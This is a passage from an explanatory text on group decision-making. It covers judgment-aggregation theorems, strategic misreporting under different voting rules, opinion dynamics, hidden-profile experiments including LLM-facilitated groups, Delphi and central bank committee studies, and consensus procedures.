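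Dietrich and List's first theorem covers any problem with a set of three or more answers that are inconsistent together but become consistent if any one is dropped. No rule for such a problem can meet all six of the theorem's conditions. Three are the same as in List and Pettit's theorem: the rule accepts any combination of members' answers, provided each member's answers are consistent, gives consistent results, and counts members equally. The other three are as follows.

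| Condition | What it requires | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise neutrality | If members split into two camps, each with its own set of answers, the same camp would win if the two swapped answers | Take the lowest estimate |
| Issuewise independence | The committee's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question | Multiply median productivity by median employment to get GDP |
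| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member switches to the committee's answers, those answers stay the same | Take the average |

Unlike systematicity, these conditions allow a different rule for each question, so using the median for productivity and another rule for GDP would not solve the problem. Averaging solves it when the questions are linked by a sum. If each member's estimate of total cost equals their estimates for parts plus labour, the averages add up too. But averaging breaks the last condition. If two members estimate 10 and 20, the average is 15, and if the first member then changes their estimate to 15, the average rises to 17.5.

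### Why resisting manipulation means taking each question separately

A committee might want to keep the last two conditions, issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, because they are needed to prevent manipulation. Dietrich and List call a rule manipulable if a member can sometimes move the committee's answer to a question towards his or her own by giving false answers. Their second theorem shows that a rule that accepts all consistent answers can avoid this only if it satisfies both conditions.

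Suppose a rule breaks independence, so that the committee's GDP figure can change even though no member's GDP estimate does. If members change their other answers one at a time, at least one member's change must move the GDP figure between a lower and a higher value. If her own estimate is above the lower value, she can pull the result up towards it by giving the answers that produce the higher value. Otherwise, she can pull the result down towards it by giving the answers that produce the lower value. Either way, she has an opportunity to manipulate the GDP figure by misreporting her other answers.

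For example, suppose the panel calculates GDP from median productivity and median employment, which gives €2,756 billion. Expert 1 believes GDP is €2,900 billion. If she reports employment of 27.4 million instead of the 25 million she believes, she becomes the median on employment, and the panel's GDP figure rises to €2,904 billion. This is almost exactly the GDP figure she wants, but she gets it by moving the panel's employment figure further from what she believes.

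Averaging satisfies independence but not reinforcement monotonicity, so members can still manipulate it by exaggerating, as with the fan forecasts.

The third theorem follows from the first two. When answers are linked in this way, no rule that resists manipulation can accept all consistent profiles, give consistent results, treat members equally and satisfy pairwise neutrality. Dietrich and List point out that members might not use their opportunities to manipulate, because they might not know the others' answers or might care about being truthful.

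Medians resist manipulation, and they are consistent in the special case where the experts can be ordered so that each one's estimates are at least as high as the previous one's on every question. The same expert is then in the middle every time, and the panel adopts that expert's answers. The GDP example has no such ordering because expert 2 has the lowest estimate of productivity and the highest of employment.

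### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

A committee that can't count on such luck has to give something up. The three managers could use any of four procedures.

| Procedure | Safe? | Wanted? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the premises and derive the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vote on the conclusion only | No official answer | No official answer | No |
| Take the questions in a fixed order (here launch, safe, wanted) | Yes | No | No |
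| Choose the consistent answers closest to the members' own | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Under the premise-based rule, the managers vote on safety and demand, and the launch decision follows from the results. This gives the company reasons for its decision, but most of the managers, or even all of them, may disagree with it. Suppose the heater must also be affordable to make, and each of three managers doubts a different one of the three premises. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so the company launches a heater that all three managers would reject.

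The reverse can happen when any one reason is enough to justify a decision. List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* gives the example of a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat. If a third of its members have scientific reasons, a third religious and a third economic, each reason fails by two to one, so a vote on the premises rejects a policy that everyone supports.

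The result can also depend on which questions count as premises. If the experts take productivity and employment as premises, GDP is €2,756 billion. If they take employment and GDP, they keep the median GDP of €2,900 billion but have to raise productivity from €106,000 to about €111,500. The order of the questions is fairly clear for a product launch, but Dietrich and List warn that it may not be for an economy or a climate system, where everything affects everything else.

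Members can manipulate the premise-based rule by lying about a premise. The engineering head thinks the heater is safe but doesn't want to launch it. If she says it is unsafe, the managers vote two to one that it is unsafe, and the launch is rejected. The company then has an official finding that the heater is unsafe, although most of its managers think it is safe. If all members care only about the conclusion, those who favour the launch will accept every premise and those who oppose it will reject every premise. List notes that the result is then the same as a vote on the launch alone. Members who care most about getting the premises right have no reason to lie.

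Even a member who cares about all the answers equally can gain by lying. In an example adapted from Endriss, a committee votes on whether a product has each of three possible faults. It will recall the product if it has fault A or B, and offer refunds if it has A or C. One member finds no faults, another finds only A, and the third finds B and C. If they vote honestly, the committee rejects each fault by two to one, so there is no recall and no refund. The third member then agrees with the committee only about fault A. If she falsely reports fault A, the committee accepts it by two to one, recalls the product and offers refunds. She then agrees with the committee on two of the five questions, the recall and the refunds, instead of one.

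The conclusion-based rule avoids these opportunities. Members vote on only one yes-or-no question, so a member who wants the committee's answer to match his own can do no better than vote honestly. (A member who wants the committee to be right may still have reasons to vote strategically, as he may under any threshold.) The drawback is that the committee has no official reasons for its decision. After the managers reject the heater, the engineers won't know whether to redesign it or leave it to marketing, and if they ask, they will learn that most managers think the heater is safe and most think customers want it.

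### A fixed order or the closest consistent answers

A committee can also vote on the questions in a fixed order, skipping any that its earlier answers have settled. The premise-based rule is a special case in which the conclusion comes last. In the heater example, the majority always loses on whichever question the managers leave until last.

| Last question | Answers by vote | What follows |
|---|---|---|
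| Launch? | Safe, wanted | Launch |
| Wanted? | Safe, no launch | Not wanted |
| Safe? | Wanted, no launch | Not safe |

This procedure gives consistent answers to every question, but it gives the chair the same kind of power as setting the order of votes in a majority cycle. A chair who wants to stop the launch can put it to a vote first. List points out that it is sometimes good for the result to depend on the order, because some questions have priority. A constitutional question, for example, should constrain votes on ordinary laws.

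The distance-based rule treats all questions alike. It applies Kemeny's rule to answers instead of rankings, choosing the consistent set of answers with the fewest total disagreements with the members. For the three managers, judging the heater safe and wanted, and launching it, produces four disagreements, two with the engineering head and two with the marketing head. Rejecting it as unwanted also produces four, as does rejecting it as unsafe, so the managers need a tie-break.

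With seven members, the rule can produce a clear winner, for example when three accept both premises, two accept only safety and two accept only demand.

| Consistent set of answers | Disagreements with members |
|---|---|
| Safe, wanted, launch | 8 |
| Safe, not wanted, no launch | 10 |
| Not safe, wanted, no launch | 10 |
| Not safe, not wanted, no launch | 13 |

The company launches the heater, because the majority against launching (four to three) is weaker than the majorities for safety and demand (five to two). Overruling the weakest majority is a reasonable compromise, but members can exploit it. If a member who accepts safety but not demand falsely reports that the heater is unsafe too, the majority for safety shrinks to four to three. Launching then ties with rejecting the heater as unsafe, so she stops the launch if ties keep the status quo.

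The chair can manipulate the distance-based rule by listing the same question twice. If the three managers also vote on a launch budget that must be approved if the launch is and rejected if it isn't, approving the launch produces six disagreements and the options it was tied with produce five each, so the tie becomes a rejection. The distance-based rule, like Kemeny's rule for rankings, also becomes very hard to compute for long lists, according to Endriss, while the premise-based rule stays easy.

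A committee that would rather leave questions open than overrule a majority can require larger majorities. For the heater, it can accept an answer only if more than two-thirds of members support it. At least one member must then support any three accepted answers, so those answers are consistent as long as that member's are. A committee of 30 would need 21 votes for each answer. The three managers in the example would need to be unanimous, so every question would stay open.

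### Which procedure finds the truth

Suppose each member has the same competence on both premises and judges them independently. A member has to be right about both to recognise a good product. If competence is 0.65 on each premise, the probability of this is 0.65², or about 0.42, so most members will tend to reject good products even though they are usually right about each premise.

List, extending work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, shows that if competence is between 0.5 and about 0.71 (the square root of one half), a vote on the premises becomes almost certain to give the right decision as the committee grows. A vote on the conclusion instead becomes almost certain to reject every product, good or bad. Above about 0.71, both procedures become reliable.

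Bovens and Rabinowicz suggested that a vote on the conclusion is sometimes better even in the lower range. List doubts this because they measured the overall share of correct decisions. If good products are very rare, a committee that rejects everything is nearly always correct but never finds a good one. This objection is weaker for a company that cares only about profit. When good products are that rare and missing one costs no more than launching a bad one, rejecting nearly everything may be the best policy.

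*The doctrinal paradox* (Alabert and Farré, 2018) avoids the dispute by calculating the two kinds of error separately. The table gives its results for a committee of 11. A "bad" product here meets exactly one of the two conditions, which makes it the hardest kind to reject.

| Competence on each premise | Good products approved, vote on premises | Good products approved, vote on conclusion | Bad products approved, vote on premises | Bad products approved, vote on conclusion |
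|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57% | 17% | 18.6% | 2.8% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 47% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| 0.8 | 98% | 83% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.03% | 0.02% |

Alabert and Farré prove that voting on the premises is better for committees of any odd size from three up if the two error rates matter equally. If they don't, the choice depends on competence. At a competence of 0.6, voting on the premises approves 40 percentage points more of the good products and 16 points more of the bad ones. Voting on the conclusion is therefore better only if the rate of bad approvals matters more than about 2.6 times as much as the rate of missed good products. At 0.7, the threshold is about 6.6 times.

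They also propose an intermediate rule, which approves a product if the members who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also outnumber those who reject the second. At a competence of 0.6, this rule approves 26% of good products and 5% of bad ones. It is the best of the three rules at that competence if approving a bad product matters three times as much as rejecting a good one.

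Taking the questions in a fixed order gives the same launch decision as voting on the premises if the launch question comes last, and the same decision as voting on the conclusion otherwise. The distance-based rule matches both premise voting and conclusion voting when they agree, and matches one of them when they conflict. Both of its error rates therefore lie between theirs.

All these results assume that members are better than chance on each premise, but members can sometimes tell that something is wrong without knowing what. List's example is a space agency's board deciding whether a shuttle is safe. Suppose one of three components is faulty, and each of five experts has a 60% chance of sensing a problem, made up of a 30% chance of blaming the faulty component and a 15% chance of blaming each of the other two. A majority votes that the shuttle is unsafe 68% of the time, but a majority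 blames the same component only 22% of the time. A board that votes component by component will therefore usually clear a faulty shuttle.

### How often the conflict arises

If three members are each equally likely to hold any of the four possible combinations of views on two premises, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give different results 9.4% of the time. For five members, the figure is 14.6%, and List reports that it approaches 25% for very large groups. Each member has only a one-in-four chance of accepting the conclusion, so a majority of a large group almost certainly rejects it, but both premises pass one time in four. By the same method, a majority cycle among three options has a probability of about 8.8% in a large group.

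How often the two procedures conflict depends heavily on how members form their views. In Alabert and Farré's committee of 11, the procedures conflict on 40% of good products if members' competence is 0.6, but on less than 1% if it is 0.9. Conflict also becomes very unlikely in a large committee if each member is more likely than not to reject one particular premise, because both procedures will then usually reject the launch.

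None of these percentages is an estimate for courts, central banks or groups in experiments. List says his results do not prove that conflicts are likely in practice, only that they deserve to be taken as seriously as other voting paradoxes. Majority cycles have turned out to be much rarer in national elections than simple models suggest, and the same could be true of these conflicts. Conflicts are also hard to count, because a committee that votes only on the conclusion leaves no record of what its members thought of the premises. For example, a central bank's rate-setters may disagree about future inflation, about employment and about how interest rates affect both, but a vote on the interest rate alone will not show whether their majority views are consistent.

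### Views that most members reject

Whichever consistent set of answers the three managers give as a group, most of them will disagree with at least one answer in it. Pettit uses such cases to argue that an organisation must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. People expect an organisation, like a person, to give reasons for what it does and to be consistent over time. Suppose the managers vote in January that the heater is safe and in March that customers want it, and the company tells its insurer and its retailers so. If the managers then vote against the launch in May, the company can launch anyway, withdraw a statement that most managers still believe, or contradict itself.

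Pettit and List take this as a reason to regard some organisations as agents in their own right, whose views are more than a tally of their members' views on each question. The example is good evidence that a company's official position can differ from the majority's, but weaker evidence that the company is an agent. A company that requires unanimity also acts against the wishes of most of its managers when one of them blocks a proposal that most support, and we can explain that without supposing that the company has a mind of its own.

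One objection is that an organisation can avoid the problem by choosing better questions. The legislature in List's example could vote on protecting the habitat without asking members for their reasons. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls such decisions "incompletely theorised agreements". Asking for reasons can destroy an agreement, since an atheist who is willing to protect the habitat may refuse to declare it part of God's creation.

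Rewording the questions is not enough, though. In *Deliberation verses outcome*, Carr imagines a dean, a professor and a registrar awarding a graduation prize that requires good grades, an outstanding thesis and activities outside class. For each criterion, a majority finds that a student meets it, yet two of the three judges would deny her the prize. Carr shows that, unless there is only one criterion, the same conflict can occur whether students must meet every criterion or just one.

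Asking managers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduces the conflict but does not remove it. Suppose each manager gives a 90% chance to a premise they accept and a 30% chance to one they reject, and treats the two premises as independent. The operations head then puts the chance that the heater is both safe and wanted at 81%, and the other two each put it at 27%, for an average of 45%. Averaging the managers' probabilities for each premise first gives 70% for both premises, and multiplying these gives 49%. The two methods now lead to different decisions only if the company's cut-off lies between 45% and 49%.

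Voting only on the launch removes the conflict, as long as nobody outside the committee needs an answer to the other questions. But a regulator may well ask whether the heater is safe. If the managers vote that it is, the company can hardly cite safety as its reason for not selling it.

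## What discussion does to members' judgments

Most committees talk before they vote, and members often change their minds during the discussion. Any rule the committee then uses combines these revised judgments. Discussion can give members facts they lacked, but it can also lead them to agree on a worse answer than a vote at the start of the meeting would have produced.

### Agreement by repeated averaging

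In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a simple model of how people reach agreement. Each member gives a weight to every member's estimate, including their own, and the weights add up to one. In each round, every member replaces their estimate with the weighted average of everyone's latest estimates:

*xᵢ*(*t* + 1) = *wᵢ₁x₁*(*t*) + *wᵢ₂x₂*(*t*) + … + *wᵢₙxₙ*(*t*),

where *xᵢ*(*t*) is member *i*'s estimate after *t* rounds and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight that member *i* gives to member *j*. An earlier version came from a researcher named French, who according to *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) wanted a model of social power, not of learning.

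Suppose a chair and two colleagues forecast first-year sales of the air purifier. The chair gives his own view a weight of 0.8 and each colleague's view 0.1. Each colleague gives the chair's view and her own a weight of 0.5 each. Their forecasts, in thousands of units, change as follows.

| Round | Chair | First colleague | Second colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56.0 | 28.0 | 21.0 |
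| 1 | 49.7 | 42.0 | 38.5 |
| 2 | 47.8 | 45.9 | 44.1 |
| 3 | 47.2 | 46.8 | 46.0 |
| Eventually | 47.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 |

Before the discussion, the three members' median sales forecast was 28,000 and their average was 35,000, both below the break-even point of 42,000. Afterwards, all three expected to sell 47,000 and voted for the launch, although nobody had learned anything new about the customers.

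The weights *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* measure how much each member's first forecast contributes to the final one. They add up to one and keep the weighted average of the forecasts the same from round to round. The chair's forecast has a weight of 0.8 in his own next forecast and 0.5 in each colleague's, so *c₁* = 0.8*c₁* + 0.5*c₂* + 0.5*c₃*. Each colleague's forecast has a weight of 0.1 in the chair's next forecast and 0.5 in her own, so *c₂* = 0.1*c₁* + 0.5*c₂*, and likewise for *c₃*. Each colleague's weight is therefore a fifth of the chair's, so the weights are 5/7, 1/7 and 1/7. The weighted average starts at (5 × 56 + 28 + 21)/7 = 47 and never changes, so the members' final forecast must be 47.

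The chair's influence comes partly from his stubbornness. If he gave himself a weight of 0.5 and each colleague 0.25, his share of the final forecast would fall from 71% to 50%. If he ignored his colleagues, it would rise to 100%. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (2025) explains that people in this model are also influential when other influential people listen to them.

Agreement reached in this way is not evidence of accuracy. If the three members' errors are independent, equally large on average and equally likely to be high or low, the expected squared error of the agreed forecast is (5/7)² + (1/7)² + (1/7)² = 0.55 times that of one member, compared with 0.33 times for a simple average. The agreed forecast is then only as accurate as a simple average of about 1.8 independent forecasts. A weight of 5/7 would be right if the chair's average squared error were a fifth of each colleague's,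 but nothing in the process checks whether it is. In the second round, both colleagues move towards the chair again, even though the chair has told them nothing since the first.

According to *A Consensual Linear Opinion Pool* (2012), the process ends in agreement if, after some number of rounds, at least one member's first opinion has some weight in everybody's current one. Members therefore don't all have to listen to each other. Lorenz and Neumann describe a variant in which members ignore views far from their own, and agreement can then fail. If the three forecasters listened only to people within 10,000 units of themselves, the two colleagues could settle on 24,500 while the chair stayed at 56,000.

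The model exaggerates how easily people give way. If the chair had started at 560,000, it would predict an agreed forecast of 407,000, whereas real colleagues would probably stop taking him seriously. *Rethinking the Micro-Foundation of Opinion Dynamics* (2019) objects that the model lets one person drag everyone else's opinion as far as they like, and proposes a weighted median instead of a weighted average. The model is more useful as a warning about ordinary disagreements, where a confident chair's estimate is within the range his colleagues find plausible.

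### Facts that only one member knows

The best reason for members to talk is that they know different things, and averaging leaves this out. In a hidden profile, the members' combined facts favour one option, but each member's own facts favour another. The committee can find the best option only if members pool what they know.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students descriptions of three candidates for student president. Based on other students' earlier ratings, candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good and four bad. Some groups received the full descriptions. In others, each member saw two of A's good points and all four bad ones, but all four of B's good points and only one bad one. Together, the members' descriptions still covered every point, and the researchers warned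 participants that other members might have different information.

Of the 18 groups with full descriptions, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with partial descriptions. In some of these 38 groups, half the members had descriptions favouring B and half had descriptions favouring C. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to bring out more facts, but it didn't help. In the groups whose members all had descriptions favouring B, support for B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% after.

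Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 0.3 probability of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that all four members know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, compared with 0.3 for a fact that only one knows. The table shows the average number of points the group would hear about each candidate.

| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
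|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the full description | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mentioned in discussion | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

A has the better record, but B sounds better in the meeting, even though nobody hides anything or argues unfairly. Stasser and Titus add that members also tend to be biased towards recalling and mentioning facts that support the option they already prefer. After the discussion, participants who had been given partial descriptions remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all known beforehand.

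The discussions changed few results. In 31 of the 56 groups, at least three of the four members preferred the same candidate before discussion, and 30 of those groups chose that candidate.

Later research supports the main finding. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups talked much more about shared facts than unshared ones and were far less likely to solve hidden profiles than groups with complete information. Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998) describes an experiment in which groups of three chose between two professors. The groups spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

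In some committees, each member's share of the facts favours the same option as the full set, so a vote without discussion will find that option. Experimenters create a hidden profile by dividing the facts to mislead every member. Nobody knows how often facts are divided this way in companies, but it seems most likely when specialists from different departments each know one serious drawback of a popular proposal.

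### Can a facilitator bring the facts out?

Two recent experiments tested whether a language model could help groups share what they know. In both, the model had access to the discussion but not to the facts or the right answer.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The groups had ten minutes to talk online. Some had no help, some saw a message asking them to share what they knew, and others had a human or GPT-4o as facilitator. GPT-4o tracked the arguments and called on quiet members. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without help. However, 23% of the GPT-4o groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without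 help, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The groups failed partly because they didn't use the facts they had heard. If the groups with GPT-4o had counted the good and bad points that members mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Their decisions depended much more on what they heard about the city that everyone's own information favoured than on what they heard about the best one. A chair who gets members to share every fact may therefore still need to make the committee count the points for and against each option.

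In a newer experiment, groups agreed on the best option more often when an LLM facilitated their discussion. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose between three job candidates. In 92 of the groups, GPT-5 summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. It messaged the whole group in half of these and each member privately in the other half. Under each arrangement, 26 of 46 groups (57%) agreed on the best candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (33%) without help.

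Some of this gain may reflect more agreement rather than better judgment, because Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with AI help were much more likely to vote unanimously. Groups that received private messages revealed an average of 1.9 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, hardly more than the 1.7 in groups without help. They still did as well as groups that received public messages, which revealed 2.3.

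The task also differed from the earlier one in ways that could matter. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, so they only had to count those ratings, and each member began with a different favourite. An older paper, *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, suggests that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe there is a demonstrably correct answer. The two experiments also used different AI models, group sizes and ways of scoring, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered.

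### Delphi and the nominal group technique

Two older procedures try to keep the exchange of reasons while limiting social pressure. In the Delphi method, members never meet:

1. A coordinator sends every member the same question.
2. Each member privately returns an estimate and, if they wish, a reason for it.
3. The coordinator sends everyone a summary of the estimates and reasons without names.
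4. Members revise their estimates, and the coordinator may repeat the last two steps.
5. The median or average of the final estimates is the group's answer.

Suppose the product committee's first forecasts for the air purifier are the same as before, with a median of 40,000. The sales head, who forecast 110,000, adds that a supermarket chain has agreed to buy 60,000. If his colleagues believe this, they may raise their forecasts to between 70,000 and 90,000, which would raise the median. If he gives no reason for his forecast, they have little reason to change theirs. The summary has no names, so they also can't defer to his rank, although in a small committee they may guess who wrote what.

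In the nominal group technique, members privately write down estimates, discuss the question face to face, and then privately write down new estimates. The group's answer is the median or average of those final estimates. Unlike in Delphi, members can ask each other what they meant, but they also know who holds which view.

The evidence for Delphi is favourable but not overwhelming. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999) reviews earlier comparisons and reports that Delphi beat the combined estimates of people who didn't interact in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. Against ordinary meetings, it won five, lost one and tied two. These counts treat small and large differences alike. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (2010), Graefe and Armstrong left out two studies that hadn't measured accuracy on numerical questions, which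 reduced the count against meetings to three wins, one loss and two ties.

Graefe and Armstrong then compared Delphi, nominal groups, prediction markets and ordinary meetings by having 227 students estimate percentages for ten factual questions. They found no significant overall difference in accuracy between the four methods. Delphi was more accurate than meetings on two questions and about as accurate on the other eight. It was also more accurate than a simple combination of the members' first estimates, while nominal groups and prediction markets improved little on that combination. With only 11 groups per method, the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Graefe and Armstrong had also deliberately chosen questions on which no member was likely to have special knowledge, so members had few facts to share that the others lacked.

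Participants preferred talking in person to communicating by computer. A company might reasonably accept a slightly less accurate forecast if the people who have to act on it are more likely to believe it.

### Committees that set interest rates

The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan tested the common belief that committees are slow and indecisive. Blinder had shared this belief after serving as vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In their 2000 paper, *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, students played two games, both alone and in groups of five.

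In the first game, a computer drew balls from an urn that was half blue and half red. At some point, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and players had to guess which colour had become more common. They earned 60 points for a correct guess and lost one point for each draw they waited after the change. In the second game, players set interest rates for a simulated economy, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%.

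| | Alone | In a group |
|---|---|---|
| Urn game: average score | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| Urn game: correct guesses | 84.3% | 89.3% |
| Interest-rate game: average score | 85.3 | 88.3 |
| Interest-rate game: first move in the right direction | 84.3% | 90.5% |

Groups scored about 3.5% higher than individuals in both games and needed no more information before acting, though they probably took more time. Their scores did not differ significantly between majority rule and unanimity. Once three or four members agreed, the others almost always agreed immediately. Blinder and Morgan could not predict a group's results well from those of its average, median or best member.

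These results show that groups did better, but not that discussion was the cause. *Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005) tested the effect of discussion separately, using a similar interest-rate game at the Bank of England. The 170 students played both alone and in committees of five, and the computer always set a committee's interest rate at its members' median vote. Members could talk in some rounds, but in others they could see only each other's anonymous votes and the effects on the economy.

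The committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. But committees that talked scored 67 and those that didn't scored 69, a difference that was not statistically significant. Taking the median vote limited the influence of each committee's worst players, and the rest of the committees' advantage seemed to come from members learning by watching what the others did. Discussion had helped in earlier trials with Bank staff. Some student committees talked only about which interest rate to set, while others discussed how the economy worked, which is more likely to teach members something.

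In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan replicated their earlier result and found no sign that groups with a designated leader did better than groups without one. Groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four.

### Several small discussions

In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) found a much larger benefit from discussion. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then had one minute to agree on an answer in groups of five, then gave new answers alone. The average of four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers.

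Navajas and colleagues found that a single group's agreed answer was not significantly better than the average of its five members' first answers. The benefit of discussion appeared only when they combined the answers of several groups. The single-group result is less famous, but it matters more for a company with one committee.

Two opposite effects explain this. Discussion reduced the errors that most people made in the same direction, perhaps because someone in the group could explain why a common guess was too low. It also brought members of each group closer together while pushing different groups further apart. A single group bears the full cost of that extra variation, but averaging several groups removes most of it. If *B* is the shared error, *V* is the variance between groups and *m* is the number of groups, the expected squared error of their average is

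*B*² + *V*/*m*.

With made-up numbers, suppose discussion cuts *B*² from 100 to 25 but raises *V* from 100 to 175.

| Groups of five | Expected squared error without discussion | Expected squared error with discussion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 150 | 113 |
| 4 | 125 | 69 |
| Very many | 100 | 25 |

Four discussion groups do better than any number of people answering without discussion. A company consulting 20 people might therefore get a better forecast by splitting them into four separate groups than by holding one large meeting.

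This result depended on discussion. When people answered a question again without having discussed it, the error of their average fell by less than 3%. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreed answers, much more than averaging their estimates. However, these were questions of fact, and nobody had a career or budget at stake.

### Speaking order and conformity

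Discussion can do harm when members treat a colleague's stated opinion as evidence without learning what it is based on. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common, and five members say in turn whether they think a proposal is good. Each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. If the first two say yes, the third should say yes even if her own signal is unfavourable, because two favourable signals outweigh one unfavourable one. The same is true of the fourth and fifth members. The committee will be unanimous, but its decision depends on only two signals.

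A unanimous yes after the open round means an 84% chance that the proposal is good, compared with 99% if all five members had written down their views first. The harm to overall accuracy is small for a committee of five, which is right 82% of the time when members speak in turn and 84% when they vote privately. With 25 members, the figures are 84% and 98%. Speaking in turn breaks the jury theorem's assumption of independent errors, even though every member is reasoning sensibly. If members announced their evidence instead of their conclusions, the speaking order would not matter.

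The calculation assumes that members are equally competent and want only to be right. A senior member who speaks first may have more influence than one signal deserves, because junior colleagues may not want to contradict him. While testing their experiment, Lombardelli and colleagues noticed that committees gathered around one computer leaned towards the choice of whoever entered the votes, so they gave each member a separate computer. They noticed this incidentally and were not testing the effect of speaking order.

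Voting records can't show how much a chair influences colleagues. *Overconfidence, Monetary Policy Committees and Chairman Dominance* (Claussen, Matsen and colleagues, 2011) notes that central bank chairs are almost never outvoted, and explains this with a model in which members are overconfident and the chair controls the agenda. But the same pattern would appear if members deferred to the chair, or if the chair listened and then proposed what the majority already wanted.

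Members who are wrong don't always give way more often than members who are right, which makes pressure to agree more damaging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that correct minorities gave way more often than incorrect ones on panels of similar judges, but less often on diverse panels.

### When a group becomes more extreme

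Groups often end a discussion with a more extreme view than their average member had at the start. This is called group polarisation. Lombardelli and colleagues cite early experiments in which members produced more arguments for the side most of them already favoured, and sometimes took stronger positions to compare well with their peers.

A committee can be justified in taking a more extreme view after discussion. Members who each have separate favourable evidence should become more confident when they learn of each other's. But if they all relied on the same market survey, sharing what they know gives them no reason to become more confident. An observer who sees only that the committee became more confident can't tell which case applies, but the members can find out by asking each other where their opinions came from.

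Lorenz and Neumann report that discussion can moderate people's views instead of polarising them, though it does so much less often on questions of value than on factual ones. They also describe a model in which members' influence on one another made a group more accurate when it voted but not when it averaged. One reason may be that influence can change a vote without changing an average. If the five forecasters of air purifier sales all moved to their average of 50,000, the average would stay the same, but a three-to-two vote against the launch would become a unanimous vote for it.

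What members could learn from each other helps explain why the experiments' results differ. Discussion can help most when members hold different facts, or when one member can give a reason that the others recognise as correct. It has less to add when they have all seen the same figures, as in the interest-rate games. It is most dangerous when members hear conclusions without reasons, or when they all arrive favouring the same wrong option.

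### Writing estimates down before the meeting

Both Delphi and the nominal group technique begin with private estimates, which prevent the first speaker from influencing the others' first answers and let the chair see how much members disagree before anyone has an incentive to hide it. If the discussion goes badly, the committee can still use the median of these estimates. The accelerator that Fitzgerald and Ray studied recorded its judges' scores before and after they met, which made it possible to compare the two.

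A record of first estimates also lets a committee ask why its answer changed. In the Delphi example, the median forecast rose because members learned of a supermarket order, and they can check that order. In the example of the stubborn chair, the median rose from 28,000 to 47,000, and nobody could name a new fact to explain the change. The members should be suspicious of that rise, even though they now agree.

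Collecting private estimates doesn't make members' judgments independent if they have all read the same misleading survey, and it doesn't bring out facts that only some members know. Stasser and Titus's participants privately recorded which candidate they preferred before they talked, but most groups whose members had partial information still chose the wrong one. A committee that suspects its members know different things should therefore ask them to write down their main facts as well as their conclusions, and read out the facts first.

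## Deciding by consensus

A committee decides by consensus when it adopts a proposal that no member still objects to. Some members may prefer another option, but all are willing to let this one go ahead. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A member makes a proposal.
2. The chair asks for objections and the reasons behind them.
3. The committee either changes the proposal to meet each objection or explains why it won't.
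4. The chair asks again. If no objection stands, the committee adopts the proposal. Otherwise the discussion continues, or the status quo stays in place.

Suppose the product committee wants to launch its air purifier in October, but the engineering head objects that the filters won't have a safety certificate until December. Her four colleagues could outvote her under majority rule, but under consensus they have to address her objection, perhaps by buying certified filters from another supplier. The proposal can therefore improve while the committee is deciding on it.

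The chair's wording affects which objections come up. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, describes how the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, tries to reach agreement. If a chair asks whether everyone is OK with a choice, people object because they prefer something else. If the chair asks whether anyone can't live with it, only people who see a serious problem are likely to speak up. In one of his examples, a chair asks the first question about two data formats, hears objections to both and wrongly concludes that the group is deadlocked.

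### When the discussion can close

Organisations that aim for consensus use different tests to decide when they have reached it.

| Test | When a proposal passes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Every member votes yes | Any member, without giving a reason |
| Consent | No member has a reasoned objection | Any member who can explain what harm it would do |
| Rough consensus | The group has properly considered and answered every objection | A member whose objection the group has not answered, in the chair's judgement |
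| Least total resistance | Members resist it less, in total, than any other option | No member alone |

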